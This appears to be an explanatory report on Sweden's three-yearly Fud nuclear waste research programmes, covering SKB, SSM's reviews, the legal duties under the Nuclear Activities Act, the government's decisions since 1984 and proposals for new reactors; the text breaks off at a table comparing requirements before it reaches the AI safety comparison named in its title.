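# Sweden's three-yearly nuclear waste research programmes and whether such reviews could work for AI safety research

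## The Swedish nuclear waste system and the organisations in it

In Sweden, companies that own nuclear reactors must dispose of their radioactive waste and pay for the disposal. Since the 1980s, they have also had to send the state a programme every three years describing the research and other work still needed for safe disposal. It is called the Fud programme, from the Swedish abbreviation for research, development and demonstration. A government agency reviews the programme and invites universities, municipalities and associations to comment. The government then decides on the programme and may attach conditions to subsequent research.

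Sweden is a good place to study whether a state can steer a company's safety research by making it submit its plans at fixed intervals. The same procedure has run there for about four decades, and a single company has written nearly all the plans. It isn't obvious what to expect. The company knows its own research better than any reviewer can, and it writes the document the reviewers read. But it needs the state's consent before it can build anything, so it has reasons to listen even to non-binding advice.

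### The waste and where it goes

Most of the waste comes from twelve power reactors at four sites: Barsebäck, Forsmark, Oskarshamn and Ringhals. Old research reactors, hospitals and industry add smaller amounts. All twelve power reactors started commercial operation between 1972 and 1985, and their owners have since permanently shut six, according to *Sweden's Eighth National Report under the Joint Convention* (2024). Regeringskansliet (the Government Offices, the staff of the ministries) produced the report for the other parties to the convention, a treaty on waste safety.

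Spent fuel is by far the most radioactive part of the waste. It cools first in pools at the power plants, and a purpose-built ship then carries it to Clab, a central interim store that opened in 1985 near the Oskarshamn plant. Clab keeps the fuel in pools under eight metres of water. Its licence allows 11,000 tonnes, up from an earlier limit of 8,000. SKB, the waste company that the nuclear power companies own together, plans to seal the fuel in canisters at a new plant next to Clab and bury it at Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar.

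Short-lived low- and intermediate-level waste goes to SFR, a final repository at Forsmark that has operated since 1988. This waste comes mostly from running the plants, and the radioactive substances that dominate it have half-lives of roughly thirty years or less. SFR lies 60 metres below the bottom of the Baltic Sea and has four rock vaults and a 50-metre-high concrete silo for the most radioactive packages, according to World Nuclear News' *Skanska contracted for Swedish repository expansion work* (2026). It can hold about 63,000 cubic metres, which is too little for the rubble and metal from dismantled reactors, so SKB is adding six vaults to bring the total to about 180,000.

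Sweden does not yet have a repository for long-lived low- and intermediate-level waste. This waste includes metal parts from the reactors and what the industry calls legacy waste, much of it from early nuclear research. Its owners store it at the power plants, in Clab and at Studsvik, once the national centre for nuclear research. SKB plans to put it in a repository called SFL. In the current design, the metal would go in a vault with a concrete barrier and the legacy waste in a vault with a clay barrier. In 2019, SKB presented an evaluation of how safe that design would be after closure. *Strålsäkerhetsmyndighetens rapport granskning och utvärdering av Fud-program*, the review of Fud 2025 by the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM), described SFL as the last facility in the system without a licence. The plants bury very low-level waste in shallow ground on their own sites.

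The method for disposing of the spent fuel is called KBS-3. Each canister has a copper shell around an insert of nodular iron. SKB will weld the lid shut, take the canister down to a tunnel about 500 metres deep in crystalline rock, surround it with bentonite, a clay that swells when wet, and fill the tunnel with more bentonite. The iron bears the pressure and the copper keeps water away from the fuel. The clay holds the canister in place and slows the movement of water and anything dissolved in it, while the rock separates all of this from people and events at the surface. After closure, the repository is meant to work without maintenance for far longer than any experiment can run. The case for its safety therefore rests on research, including laboratory tests, field trials and models, and on judgements about how far one can extrapolate from them. One long dispute is about how fast the copper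 would corrode.

### How a demand for proof became a duty to do research

Nuclear waste became a political issue in Sweden in the early 1970s, when opponents of nuclear power argued that it was immoral to run reactors without a solution for the spent fuel. After the 1976 election, a coalition divided over nuclear power took office, and its compromise was the Stipulation Act of 1977. The Act required the owner of a new reactor to show, before starting it, that the spent fuel could be handled with "absolute safety". The power companies' joint company began an intensive project and by 1978 had produced two disposal methods, KBS-1 for waste from reprocessed fuel and KBS-2 for fuel that would not be reprocessed. The Nuclear Power Inspectorate (SKI) approved them on 27 March 1979. The accident at Three Mile Island in the United States began the next day, and Sweden held a referendum on nuclear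 power in 1980 before it let more reactors start. Because the Stipulation Act required proof only before a reactor started, owners had less reason to continue the research afterwards. The Nuclear Activities Act, which replaced it in 1984, gave owners a continuing obligation to carry out the research and account for it. KBS-3 became the reference method at about the same time.

### Who answers to whom

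The reactor owners bear the legal duty, and SKB carries it out for them. It does the research, writes the Fud programmes, applies for licences and builds the facilities. SKB says its latest programme covers plans for the coming six years, with particular emphasis on operations that do not yet have a licence. For three decades SKB also ran an underground laboratory at Äspö, near Oskarshamn. By 2024 it was finishing the last experiments there and preparing to close the underground part. Much of the research on KBS-3 is therefore done, and reviewers today have less of it left to influence than they did in 1990.

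The owners also provide the money. They pay a fee on the electricity they produce into the Nuclear Waste Fund, which the state controls and which pays for most of the disposal work. They pay directly for disposing of the operating waste that goes to SFR. The state has ultimate responsibility if the companies fail. A 2020 amendment to the law also made clear that the state takes over a repository once SKB has permanently sealed it, as SKB explains in its account of the licensing process. The government therefore has its own stake in the quality of the research.

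Three agencies in turn have been responsible for reviewing the programmes. The National Board for Spent Nuclear Fuel (SKN), which dates from 1981, coordinated the review of SKB's plans and sponsored some research to complement SKB's. The government abolished SKN on 1 July 1992 and gave its tasks to SKI (SKI, *Annual Report 1992/93*, 1993), which was already the safety regulator for the reactors. In 2008 SKI merged with the Radiation Protection Institute to form SSM, which has reviewed the programmes ever since. SKN specialised in nuclear waste, whereas SSM reviews the research plans, examines licence applications for the same repositories and inspects the plants. A request from SSM can reach SKB by any of these routes, which makes the influence of its research reviews harder to trace.

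SSM sends the government an opinion on each programme and may propose conditions, but the government makes the final decision. The government approved the continuation of the programme on 18 June 2026, according to Regeringskansliet's *Regeringen godkänner fortsatt program för slutförvar* (2026).

Until the end of 2022 the government had a second adviser, a small council of academics that at first included a theologian. The government set it up in 1985 because the energy minister, Birgitta Dahl, had come to think that the organisations responsible for waste took too narrow an engineering view. The council was first abbreviated as KASAM and attached to SKN. It became more independent in 1992 and from 2007 used the short name Kärnavfallsrådet, the Nuclear Waste Council. It held seminars, wrote reports on the state of knowledge and gave the government its own assessment of each Fud programme,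 separate from the regulator's. In its opinion on Fud 2022, the last it wrote, Kärnavfallsrådet described itself as an interdisciplinary committee tasked with investigating and clarifying waste questions and advising the government on them.

In July 2022 the government announced that the council's mandate would end with the year. In September the council asked for an extension, partly because a new government had signalled that it wanted new reactors, and on 3 November that government refused. Grauers Berggren, Fabricius and colleagues (2022), in *Utredning av Kärnavfallsrådet*, a study that the council commissioned from the consultancy Oxford Research, record that both governments gave the same reason, which was that the job was done now that the decision on a repository for spent fuel had come. But the council had repeatedly argued that decades of research, construction and operation still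 lay ahead and needed broad outside review.

Two municipalities host the main facilities. Oskarshamn has Clab and will have the encapsulation plant, and Östhammar has SFR and will have the repository for spent fuel. Each must adopt detailed development plans and grant building permits before SKB can build. Both also comment on the Fud programmes, as do environmental associations. This work takes staff time and expertise, which need funding. In *Långsiktig finansiering av kommuners och ideella föreningars medverkan i frågor om slutförvar* (2022), the environment ministry, Miljödepartementet, proposed letting the associations draw on the nuclear waste fee again for some of their work on the continued licensing. It also proposed widening the municipalities' right to draw on the fee.

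### The licences and the state of construction

Reviewing a research programme and licensing a repository are separate procedures, though they involve many of the same people. SKB must apply for a licence under two laws. SSM prepares the case under the Nuclear Activities Act, and the Land and Environment Court prepares it under the Environmental Code. The government decides both cases, and the court then sets detailed environmental conditions. According to SSM's *A step-wise review*, SKB still needs SSM's approval for construction, then trial operation, then routine operation, and the government's approval for the final closure.

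| Step | Repository for spent fuel | Extension of SFR |
|---|---|---|
| SKB applies | 2011 | 2014 |
| SSM endorses the application under the Nuclear Activities Act | 23 January 2018 | 22 October 2019 |
| Government grants the licence | 27 January 2022 | 22 December 2021 |
| Court grants the environmental permit | autumn 2024 | December 2022 |
| SSM approves rock excavation | still reviewing in August 2025 | November 2024 |

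The licence for spent fuel came four years after SSM's endorsement because of questions about the long-term durability of the copper canister. On the day SSM endorsed the application, the court told the government that the repository was permissible only if SKB supplied more evidence on this point. SKB did so in March 2019, and the government sent the new material out for comment, according to SSM's *Final repository for radioactive waste and spent nuclear fuel*. In 2021 the government asked for comments again, on two new studies of the canister's materials and on results from a long-running experiment at Äspö. SSM replied that none of it changed its assessment.

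Of the two projects, the SFR extension is further along. Blasting began in January 2025. In July 2026 SKB signed a contract worth about one billion kronor with the construction firm Skanska for the new caverns. SKB expects to start test operation in 2030 or 2031.

The British government's Committee on Radioactive Waste Management visited Forsmark in September 2026 and wrote that construction of the spent fuel repository had been under way since 2025 (*UK's Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) visit to Sweden's radioactive waste facilities*, reposted by nuclear-news, 2026). However, although the environmental permit lets SKB work above ground, SKB may not excavate rock for the repository until SSM has approved its safety analysis, and SSM does not appear to have done so by late 2026. SKB signed an agreement with Implenia in June 2025 for the access routes down to 500 metres, according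 to a notice on SKB's page *Government says yes to extension of existing final repository*.

A finished repository would not settle what happens to waste from new reactors. The licence covers fuel from the existing reactors, and in 2024 the government was planning for new capacity equal to about ten large reactors by 2045. That year it also had an inquiry working out how the waste programme would have to change to take the new reactors' waste.

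### What would count as steering

Steering means a change in the topic, timing or thoroughness of SKB's research that can be traced to a review and would probably not have happened without it. Showing that a review steered the research requires a demand in the review, a later change in the work, and no better explanation for that change. The reviews contain many demands, and it is often possible to find a later change, but ruling out other explanations is hard.

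In its review of Fud 2025, SSM wrote that SKB needs to make its plans for the SFL repository more concrete and detailed in Fud 2028 and after. Fuller plans in Fud 2028 would not be enough to show that the review had steered SKB, because SKB has to design SFL eventually whatever SSM writes, and by 2028 it will be three years closer to doing so. They would be evidence of steering only alongside other signs, such as an earlier timetable or a study that SKB had previously declined to do. SKB might also write a longer chapter and carry on with the same research, which would make the report more useful but would not be steering.

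Some of the changes SKB made are better explained by outside pressure than by the Fud reviews. In the early 1980s SKB sent drilling teams to possible repository sites without telling the local communities first, and met fierce protests. By the early 1990s it had made local approval a key condition for choosing a site. The protesters had pushed for that change, and KASAM's seminars had helped engineers to see why it mattered, so finding the same request in a programme review would be weak evidence by itself that the review caused the change. A clearer case is the evidence on copper that SKB supplied in 2019 in response to a court in a licensing procedure. The Fud reviews dealt with the same subject, but that alone doesn't show that they led SKB to supply the evidence.

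Errors in the other direction are just as possible, because a company that expects criticism may do the work beforehand, so that no reviewer has to ask for it. Advance contact makes this more likely. *Strålsäkerhetsmyndighetens yttrande över Fud-program 2025* (2026) notes that when the government decided on Fud 2022, it set a condition that SKB must seek SSM's views before drawing up Fud 2025. Influence of that kind may be recorded in minutes and drafts but never appear in a published review.

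The study of the Nuclear Waste Council ran into the same difficulty. Grauers Berggren and colleagues interviewed 36 people from the council, SSM, SKB, the municipalities, the environmental movement and elsewhere. Nearly all agreed that the council's publications had been relevant. Municipalities and environmental groups valued the council highly as an independent source of knowledge, while officials and industry were more doubtful. But the consultants found it hard to identify any concrete effect the council had had on the repository process, and they recommended a larger study of what would have happened without it. They had only two months, so their failure to find effects is weak evidence that there were none. Their study does show that asking people whether a review was useful reveals little about its influence. Tracing that influence requires following particular demands through the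 documents, from the review in which they appeared to the research that did or did not change.

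## What the law requires and how one review runs

Three consecutive sections of the Nuclear Activities Act create the duty to submit a Fud programme. Section 10 makes anyone with a licence for nuclear activities responsible for disposing of the waste safely and dismantling the facilities afterwards. Under section 11, holders of reactor licences must also make sure that someone does the research and development needed for this. Section 12 requires them to set out that work in a programme and submit it every third year. The law therefore requires only the research that safe disposal needs, and a reviewer who wants more has to argue that safe disposal depends on it.

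Every company with a licence to possess or operate a power reactor has this duty. According to an unofficial English translation, *The Act on Nuclear Activities (1984:3)*, each must prepare the programme "in consultation with other reactor operators" or arrange for someone else to do so. SKB can therefore write one programme for all of them, but SSM must decide in its review whether the owners, rather than SKB, have met the requirements of section 12.

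The programme must give an overview of all the measures that may be needed and describe in more detail what the owners intend to do over at least the next six years. A new programme is due every three years, so consecutive plans overlap. Fud 2025 covers 2026 to 2031 in detail, and Fud 2028 must do the same for at least 2029 to 2034. SKB must therefore describe its plans for 2029 to 2031 twice. SSM can criticise them the first time and check, before the work begins, whether SKB has changed them.

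A government ordinance sets the procedure. Under its section 25, SKB submits the programme to SSM in September. Under section 26, SSM must review four things:

- the research and development that SKB plans
- the research results that SKB reports
- alternative methods of handling and storing the waste
- the measures that the owners intend to take.

The government may then set any conditions it considers necessary for the continued research and development. Section 12 does not otherwise restrict these conditions, so its wording would allow the government to order a particular experiment.

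In practice the government can ask for much less. When it decided on Fud 2022, on 20 December 2023, it set three conditions, which SSM's *Granskning och utvärdering av Fud-program 2025* (2026) reproduces. SKB had to ask SSM how to present research on facilities that already had a licence, keep reporting how it planned to preserve information about the waste for later generations, and carefully consider the other comments from SSM and the Nuclear Waste Council. None of these conditions required SKB to start, repeat or speed up a study. The first two concerned SKB's reporting, and SKB could meet the third by considering the comments and rejecting them.

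SSM notes that the rules for waste from hospitals, industry and research facilities contain no matching duty to do research, though SKB has agreed by contract to dispose of much of this waste. Lund University asked for waste from outside the nuclear industry to have priority in Fud 2025, but sections 10 to 12 do not oblige the reactor owners to give it priority.

### What "comprehensive" means

Section 11 requires research that is *allsidig*, literally "all-sided", which the English translation renders as "comprehensive". The Act does not define the word. In his foreword to Blomstrand's *Svensk kärnenergi* (2005), a history of Swedish nuclear law, SKI's chief lawyer Ingvar Persson advised readers of the Act to look for the legislature's purpose in the preparatory works. According to the bill behind the Act, the industry should not commit itself to one disposal method before it knew enough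 to judge that method's safety.

SKB, then called SKBF, wrote its first programme under the Act in February 1984. SKBF's *Kärnbränslecykelns slutsteg* (1984) takes "comprehensive" to mean that the company should compare different methods. The ordinance supports this reading, since alternative methods are one of the four things SSM must review.

The word can also mean that research on a chosen method should cover every question that matters for its safety. In 2026 SSM seems to have used it mostly in this sense. It found the research in Fud 2025 "sufficiently comprehensive" after reviewing work on fuel, canisters, cement, clay, rock, ecosystems and climate. SSM's opinion to the government, *Fud-program 2025* (2026), cites the parts of the review report that cover planned research, results and intended measures. It cites none for alternative methods, and the 74-page report has no section on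 them.

One anti-nuclear association, Folkkampanjen mot kärnkraft och kärnvapen in Sundsvall, objected to this, arguing that Fud 2025 treated KBS-3 as the final choice and that a research programme should test whether the method itself is safe in the long term. The ordinance gives the objection some support, because it still lists alternative methods and makes no exception once a method has a licence. But "comprehensive" is a vague standard, and neither the Act nor the ordinance specifies how much work on alternatives is enough after the government has licensed one method. SSM therefore has wide discretion, and an owner who does little on alternatives runs only a small legal risk as long as SSM is satisfied with the rest of the programme.

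### What happens if an owner does not comply

SKBF submitted the first programme with its 1983 report on KBS-3 to support applications to load fuel at two new reactors, Forsmark 3 and Oskarshamn 3. At that time the Act made a research programme part of the case for such a licence, so a poor programme could have delayed two finished power plants. Today's owners already have operating reactors, so the state would have to take action against an owner that submitted a poor programme.

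SSM may order a licence holder to comply with the Act or with a condition. If the licence holder does not comply, SSM may carry out the measure itself at the licence holder's expense. This rule is in section 18, in the wording that took effect on 1 August 2026 through Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i lagen (1984:3) om kärnteknisk verksamhet* (2026), an amending Act in the official series of Swedish statutes. For research, the rule would presumably let SSM commission a study that the government had made a condition and charge the owners for it.

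The English translation, which follows an earlier wording of the Act, lists two more sanctions. SSM may attach a conditional fine to the duties in sections 10 to 12, which the owner pays only if it fails to comply. Anyone who intentionally or negligently breaches a condition issued under the Act risks a fine or up to two years in prison.

The state can also revoke the reactor's licence, but the Act makes this hardest for breaches of the research duties. Under section 15, whoever granted the licence may revoke it for a breach of section 11 or 12 only if there are extraordinary reasons of safety. A breach of a safety condition in the licence, or of the section 13 duty to pay for the waste work and have enough staff for it, need only matter substantially for safety. An owner could therefore lose its licence more easily for underfunding the research than for funding the wrong research.

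Revoking the licence would also be a strange remedy because, on a literal reading of the law, it would end the duty that the owner had breached. The research duties in sections 11 and 12 apply to companies that hold a licence. Section 14 preserves the disposal duty in section 10 after a licence ends, but it does not mention the research duties.

Because of these sanctions, it matters whether a reviewer's wish becomes a condition. If SSM criticises SKB's plans for an experiment and SKB doesn't change them, it has broken no rule unless the programme as a whole falls short of section 12. A condition requiring the experiment would be enforceable, while one that only requires SKB to consider SSM's comments is enforceable in theory, but a breach would be very hard to prove.

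### How approving a programme differs from licensing a facility

A company that wants to build a repository has to show that a particular facility on a particular site will be safe. Since June 2026, Svensk författningssamling's *Förordning om ändring i förordningen (1984:14) om kärnteknisk verksamhet* (2026) has required its application to include a site assessment, a first preliminary safety report and an account of how the company will organise the work. The application also needs an environmental impact assessment. The test for a Fud programme is easier to meet. SSM describes the main purpose of the review as judging whether the owners' plans make it likely that they will meet their general obligations under section 10. Approval of the programme doesn't give SKB permission to build anything, and SSM can still reject a safety report that rests on research described in an approved programme.

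The two procedures also offer different chances to object. Under Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i lagen (1984:3) om kärnteknisk verksamhet* (2026), an amending Act of May 2026 with the same title as the June one, decisions made under the 1984 Act by someone other than the government can be appealed to a land and environment court. Environmental associations may appeal such decisions on licences and licence conditions. The government decides on Fud programmes, so those decisions cannot be appealed this way, and an association that dislikes the outcome has to wait for the next consultation or a licensing case.

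The programme directly affects licensing decisions in one case. Companies may store or dispose of foreign nuclear waste in Sweden only with a special licence, which the state may grant only if this would not make the section 12 programme harder to carry out. Otherwise the law keeps the procedures separate. Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om regeringens godkännande av kärntekniska anläggningar* (2026) adds a third kind of approval, unrelated to research programmes, by which the government can approve a planned nuclear facility before SSM examines the licence application.

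Until a facility is licensed, research for it falls under Section 11. After that, SSM's safety regulations require the licence holder to do the research needed to keep the facility safe, and SSM checks this as part of its ordinary supervision. SSM therefore expects a Fud programme to cover licensed facilities in outline and the others in depth.

In Fud 2025, SKB gave less detail on KBS-3 and the extension of SFR because the government had licensed both. That left SFL as the main subject SSM could expect to influence. Several of the bodies that commented complained that the reduced detail made the programme less open.

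### Who pays

Under section 13, the owners must pay for everything that sections 10 to 12 require, including the research. The Nuclear Waste Fund covers only part of this cost, because the Financing Act applies to spent fuel and to waste that arises after a reactor has shut down permanently. Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i lagen (2006:647) om finansiering av kärntekniska restprodukter* (2026) keeps that limit and explicitly excludes waste from uranium mining.

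The fee has to match what the work will cost, so SKB submits a new cost estimate every three years. The National Debt Office, which manages the state's borrowing and guarantees, examines the estimate and proposes fees to the government. SKB's 2025 report bases the estimate on a reference scenario that includes the existing facilities, SFL, the extension of SFR, the encapsulation plant and the spent fuel repository. It also includes laboratories, technology development, safety analysis and a share of SKB's general administration. Most of the estimate is for building and running facilities, so the total is a poor guide to SKB's research spending.

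The estimates and the Fud programmes describe much of the same work, but different agencies examine them. Money isn't among the four things that SSM has to review in a programme, so it can find a research plan comprehensive without deciding whether SKB has budgeted enough for it. If a demand for more research raises SKB's estimate, it tends to raise the fee the owners pay, which gives them a financial reason to question demands that they think will not make disposal safer. They also have a reason to accept some demands, since a problem that emerges during licensing can delay a very large construction project.

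### The review of Fud 2025

SKB submitted Fud 2025 on 30 September 2025, the last day the ordinance allowed. One of the programme's five chapters, on continued research and development, covered the longest-term questions. In it, SKB reported results from 2023 to 2025 and set out its plans to 2031. Before writing the programme, SKB held three meetings with SSM about how to present research on the licensed facilities, as the government's condition required.

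SSM invited about fifty organisations to comment by the end of the year. Thirty replied, ten of them to say they had no comments. The other twenty included universities, municipalities, a county administrative board, state agencies, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, and associations both for and against nuclear power.

Few of them examined the research itself. The municipality of Oskarshamn wrote that it had not taken a position on the science or the engineering. Swedac, the accreditation agency, asked only whether the bodies that would test and inspect SKB's components had to be accredited. The Academy of Sciences thought the research proposals logical and well argued. KTH, the technical university in Stockholm, found the programme clear on the whole but criticised SKB for ignoring results from ongoing research. KTH had the expertise to support that criticism, and comments of that kind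 could change a research plan.

During the consultation, a case officer and a working group of eleven carried out SSM's own review. They compared the programme with the law, the government's decision on Fud 2022, SSM's earlier comments and what SSM knew from supervising and licensing SKB's facilities. That supervision and licensing work gives SSM an advantage over an outside reviewer, because it sees internal safety reports that SKB does not put in a Fud programme.

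SSM finished its review on 27 March 2026. It concluded that the owners had met section 12 and the conditions on Fud 2022, and that SKB had in all essential respects taken account of earlier comments from SSM and the Nuclear Waste Council. It proposed one condition, that SKB consult SSM about SFL before Fud 2028, and asked the government to urge SKB and the owners to consider the other comments in its report. Those comments fill most of the report's 74 pages, and none would be binding under this proposal.

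The government approved the programme on 18 June 2026, and Regeringskansliet announced the decision the same day. The government can approve a programme with the proposed conditions, with different ones or with none, so the approval alone does not show that it adopted SSM's condition. The requirement to consult on SFL should count as SSM's proposal unless the text of the decision confirms it.

The whole procedure took 261 days for Fud 2025, compared with about fifteen months each for Fud 92 and Fud 2022. The government's decision took 83 days for Fud 2025, down from about nine months for Fud 2022. SSM's review took about as long both times, at 178 days for Fud 2025 and about six months for Fud 2022, which it sent to the government in March 2023. The closure of the Nuclear Waste Council can't explain the change, since it came before SSM finished reviewing Fud 2022. A likelier reason is that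 the government had less to decide, now that both large repositories had their licences.

After a fast decision, SKB knows what the government wants and has more than two years left before the next programme. After Fud 2022 it had about 21 months. The extra time matters if a condition is supposed to change the research itself rather than how SKB describes it, because many of the experiments take years.

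### Proposals to change the system

Two government inquiries have looked at these rules in the past decade. The government appointed the first, Kärntekniklagutredningen (2019), on 29 June 2017 to examine whether the Nuclear Activities Act and its ordinance needed changing. The inquiry proposed a new Act, but Parliament kept the 1984 Act and the duty to submit programmes.

The second inquiry, Kärnkraftsprövningsutredningen, considered waste from any new reactors Sweden builds, which may use different fuel and belong to companies with no stake in SKB. *Ny kärnkraft i Sverige* (2025), the inquiry's report, proposes a separate system for this waste under a new Act. A national waste organisation would draft a strategy for all of it, and the government would adopt the strategy every three years. Each holder of a licence for a new reactor would have its own research programme.

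| | Current rules | Proposal for new reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the programme | All reactor owners together, through SKB | Each licence holder separately |
| How often | Every three years | Every three years |
| Who decides on it | The government, after SSM's opinion | SSM |
| Facilities that have a licence | Included, now in less detail | Left out |
| Relation to a national strategy | None in section 12 | The programme follows the strategy |

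The inquiry argued that owners should have separate programmes because they need different research. A company with a small lead-cooled reactor would have little use for a plan that SKB wrote for conventional reactors. A company that used the same kind of fuel as today's reactors and disposed of it by the KBS-3 method might need no further basic research. The inquiry thought that research needed by several owners could be identified through licensing, supervision and the national organisation.

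SSM's *Ny kärnkraft i Sverige* (2025), its response to the inquiry in December 2025, supported a new Act and a national strategy but opposed much of the research proposal. SSM's main argument was that no owner could deal with some of the technical questions alone. Waste from several owners may end up in one repository, and the radiation dose limit applies to the repository as a whole, so the doses from each owner's waste have to be added together. The types of waste can also affect the choice of site and the design. SSM thought each repository would probably need a joint research plan. It also rejected the idea that KBS-3 would automatically suit new fuel from conventional reactors, because that depends on the fuel and the site, and a new repository may need a new site.

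This seems a good argument against wholly separate programmes, but not against separate chapters. A joint plan for each repository could still leave each owner responsible for research on its own fuel. SSM suggested something similar when it wrote that the individual programmes could include a requirement to coordinate.

SSM also worried that research would become less comprehensive if, as proposed, the strategy came before each programme. An owner could leave out a question because the strategy had already settled it, even when only research could show whether the strategy was right.

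SSM had encouraged SKB to write less about licensed facilities in Fud 2025, but it opposed a rule that would remove them from the programmes for both existing and new owners. It did so because the current rules let it ask for more detail if a problem turns up. A legal exemption would take away that option and could limit the government's power to set conditions. The inquiry had relied on SSM's step-by-step approval of each facility to cover such research, but it also proposed that sections 11 and 12 should not apply to reactors licensed after 1 July 2026. SSM replied that it would then be unable to follow up the research in the way the inquiry described.

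If SSM made the final decision as well as reviewing the programme, the process could take less time, and the government would no longer be able to weaken or ignore a condition. But owners could presumably challenge an unfavourable decision in court, and SSM asked the legislature to settle whether they could appeal and to which court. SSM also warned that its time limit might be too short if several owners submitted programmes at once. Today it reviews one programme every three years, which occupies a dozen of its staff for much of six months.

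The government has also looked at how owners of new reactors would pay. In *Ändring av uppdraget till Riksgäldskontoret att utreda finansiering av omhändertagande*, the climate and enterprise ministry (Klimat- och näringslivsdepartementet) gave the National Debt Office until 31 March 2026 to submit its final report on this.

Parliament has since changed the rules on licensing new facilities, but the two amending Acts of May and June 2026 did not change section 12 or introduce separate programmes. A company that gets a licence for a new power reactor under these rules has the same duty as today's owners, which includes consulting them.

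The law can make companies write a plan and make the state read and answer it, but both can comply without anyone's research changing. After Fud 2025, SSM concluded that SKB had taken account of nearly everything in the previous round of comments. Miljöorganisationernas kärnavfallsgranskning, an environmental group that follows the waste programme, referred SSM to what it had written about Fud 2022, because it thought most of that still applied. Both could be right, since SKB can consider a comment thoroughly without changing what it does.

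## Four decades of programmes and government decisions

The series of reviews is better evidence of influence than any single review, which shows little more than whether the regulator was satisfied with one programme. The series shows which comments the reviewers had to repeat, which of them SKB eventually acted on, and whether the government's requirements concerned the research or only SKB's description of it.

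SKB has submitted fourteen programmes, one every three years since 1986. The table also includes the 1984 programme and three supplements. *SKIs och regeringens ställningstaganden till SKBs forsknings- och utvecklingsprogram* (Löfgren and Andersson 1998), a study commissioned by SKI, gives the dates up to 1996. *Utvecklingen av KBS-3-metoden* (Söderberg 2010), a history commissioned by SKB, gives those for 2008 and 2009. A range of years means that the government decided at some point between the regulator's opinion and SKB's next submission. The counts below exclude the terms of decisions marked with a dash.

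| Programme | Main emphasis | Reviewer | Decision | Conditions, supplement or other demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 programme | Further work on KBS-3 | SKI | 28 June 1984 | None; final choice of method left open |
| Fud 86 | Overview of disposal principles; plan for an underground laboratory | SKN | 26 November 1987 | No conditions; SKB to follow SKN's views as far as possible |
| Fud 89 | First stepwise plan for choosing a site | SKN | 20 December 1990 | No conditions; SKB to follow alternatives and examine a demonstration stage |
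| Fud 92 | KBS-3 as the main method; demonstration | SKI | 16 December 1993 | Supplement |
| Supplement to Fud 92 | Siting factors | SKI | 18 May 1995 | Accepted, with expectations for the later licence application |
| Fud 95 | Encapsulation and a repository for spent fuel | SKI | 19 December 1996 | Systems analysis; safety assessment before site investigations |
| Fud 98 | KBS-3 ahead of the site investigations | SKI | 1999 or 2000 | Supplement |
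| Supplement to Fud 98 | Systems analysis and safety assessment | SKI | 2001 | – |
| Fud 2001 | Research on long-term safety | SKI | 2002–2004 | – |
| Fud 2004 | Making and sealing canisters | SKI | 2005–2007 | – |
| Fud 2007 | Technology for each barrier in KBS-3 | SKI | 20 November 2008 | Supplement by 31 March 2009 |
| Supplement to Fud 2007 | Low- and intermediate-level waste; alternative methods | SSM | 10 December 2009 | Filed; SKB to use the comments in Fud 2010 |
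| Fud 2010 | Last programme before the application for the spent fuel repository | SSM | 2011–2013 | – |
| Fud 2013 | Technology development for KBS-3 | SSM | 2014–2016 | Two conditions |
| Fud 2016 | Technology development and decommissioning | SSM | March 2018 | Four conditions and an instruction to keep the structure |
| Fud 2019 | Update of Fud 2016, with more on SFL | SSM | 2020–2022 | Conditions |
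| Fud 2022 | Plans for 2023–2028 and for the remaining facilities | SSM | 20 December 2023 | Three conditions |
| Fud 2025 | Facilities without a licence, mainly SFL | SSM | 18 June 2026 | Approved; SSM had proposed one condition |

SKB originally called Fud 86 and Fud 89 "FoU" programmes, short for research and development. It added "demonstration" to the name in 1992, which SKI took as a sign that the work was moving into an applied phase.

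The programmes' emphasis mostly followed SKB's timetable. SKB's *Fud-program 2004* (2004) explains that the programme concentrated on canisters because SKB was about to apply for permission to build the encapsulation plant. After the 2011 application for the repository, *Resolved and Remaining Issues for KBS-3*, by Olsson and Pers of SKB (2014), described the next task as turning schematic solutions into an industrial process. Fud 2016 gave decommissioning its own part after the owners decided to close the oldest reactors early. A reader could guess most of the second column from the dates of SKB's applications and the reactor closures, without reading the reviews.

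### Why SKB counts eighteen programmes

SKB called Fud 2025 its eighteenth research programme, although the law has required only fourteen. In its preface to Fud 89, SKB (1989) called that programme the second, so the count then began in 1986. By 2016 SKB had changed its count. Its *Research programme in a new form* lists Fud 2016 as the fifteenth, although it was the eleventh under the three-year rule.

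The 1984 programme and the three supplements would account for the difference exactly. This is an inference, because SKB's announcements do not list the eighteen documents, but the numbers for 2016, 2019 and 2025 all fit it. If it is correct, the eighteen include three supplements that exist because the government thought the preceding programme had left something out.

### What the government decided

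There is no sign that the government has ever found that a programme failed to meet the law's requirements. The fourteen regular programmes divide as follows.

| Outcome | Programmes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted without conditions | Fud 86, Fud 89 | 2 |
| Accepted with conditions or similar requirements | Fud 95, Fud 2013, Fud 2016, Fud 2019, Fud 2022 | 5 |
| Supplement required | Fud 92, Fud 98, Fud 2007 | 3 |
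| Found not to meet the law | None | 0 |
| Not classified | Fud 2001, Fud 2004, Fud 2010, Fud 2025 | 4 |

The government's acceptance of Fud 86 and Fud 89 without conditions is little evidence of their quality. Löfgren and Andersson describe the power to set conditions as new at the time of Fud 92, so the government did not yet have it when it decided on those two programmes. It attached some requirement to every later programme in the first four rows. But the sample is probably biased, because conditions are recorded in later reviews when the regulator checks them, while an approval without conditions is easy to miss. Some of the four unclassified decisions may well have been unconditional.

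The government can order a supplement even when a programme meets the legal requirements. In a single decision, it found that Fud 2007 met section 12 and ordered more material. SKB had about four months to produce it, which was long enough to summarise what is known about deep boreholes, one of the things the government wanted, but not to do much new research on them. *Komplettering av Fud-program 2007* (2009) covers low- and intermediate-level waste and alternative disposal methods. The government filed the supplement in December 2009 and said it assumed that SKB would take account of the reviewers' comments in Fud 2010.

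The lack of rejections may mean that SKB wrote adequate programmes every time, or that the test is so general that any serious programme passes it. The treatment of delays suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right. SSM noted in its *Statement of the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority concerning RD&D Programme 2016* (2017) that a safety evaluation of SFL, which SKB had promised for 2016, would not be ready until 2018. SSM stressed that the evaluation had to be good enough to guide later decisions and said it would follow the work closely, but it still found that the owners had met their obligations.

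### From new analyses to better reports

The government's requirements fall into four main kinds: new content, more detail, consultation with the regulator, and the form of reporting. The table compares three earlier decisions with three later ones.

| Kind of requirement | Fud 92, Fud 95 and Fud 2007 | Fud 2013, Fud 2016 and Fud 2022 |
|---|---|---|
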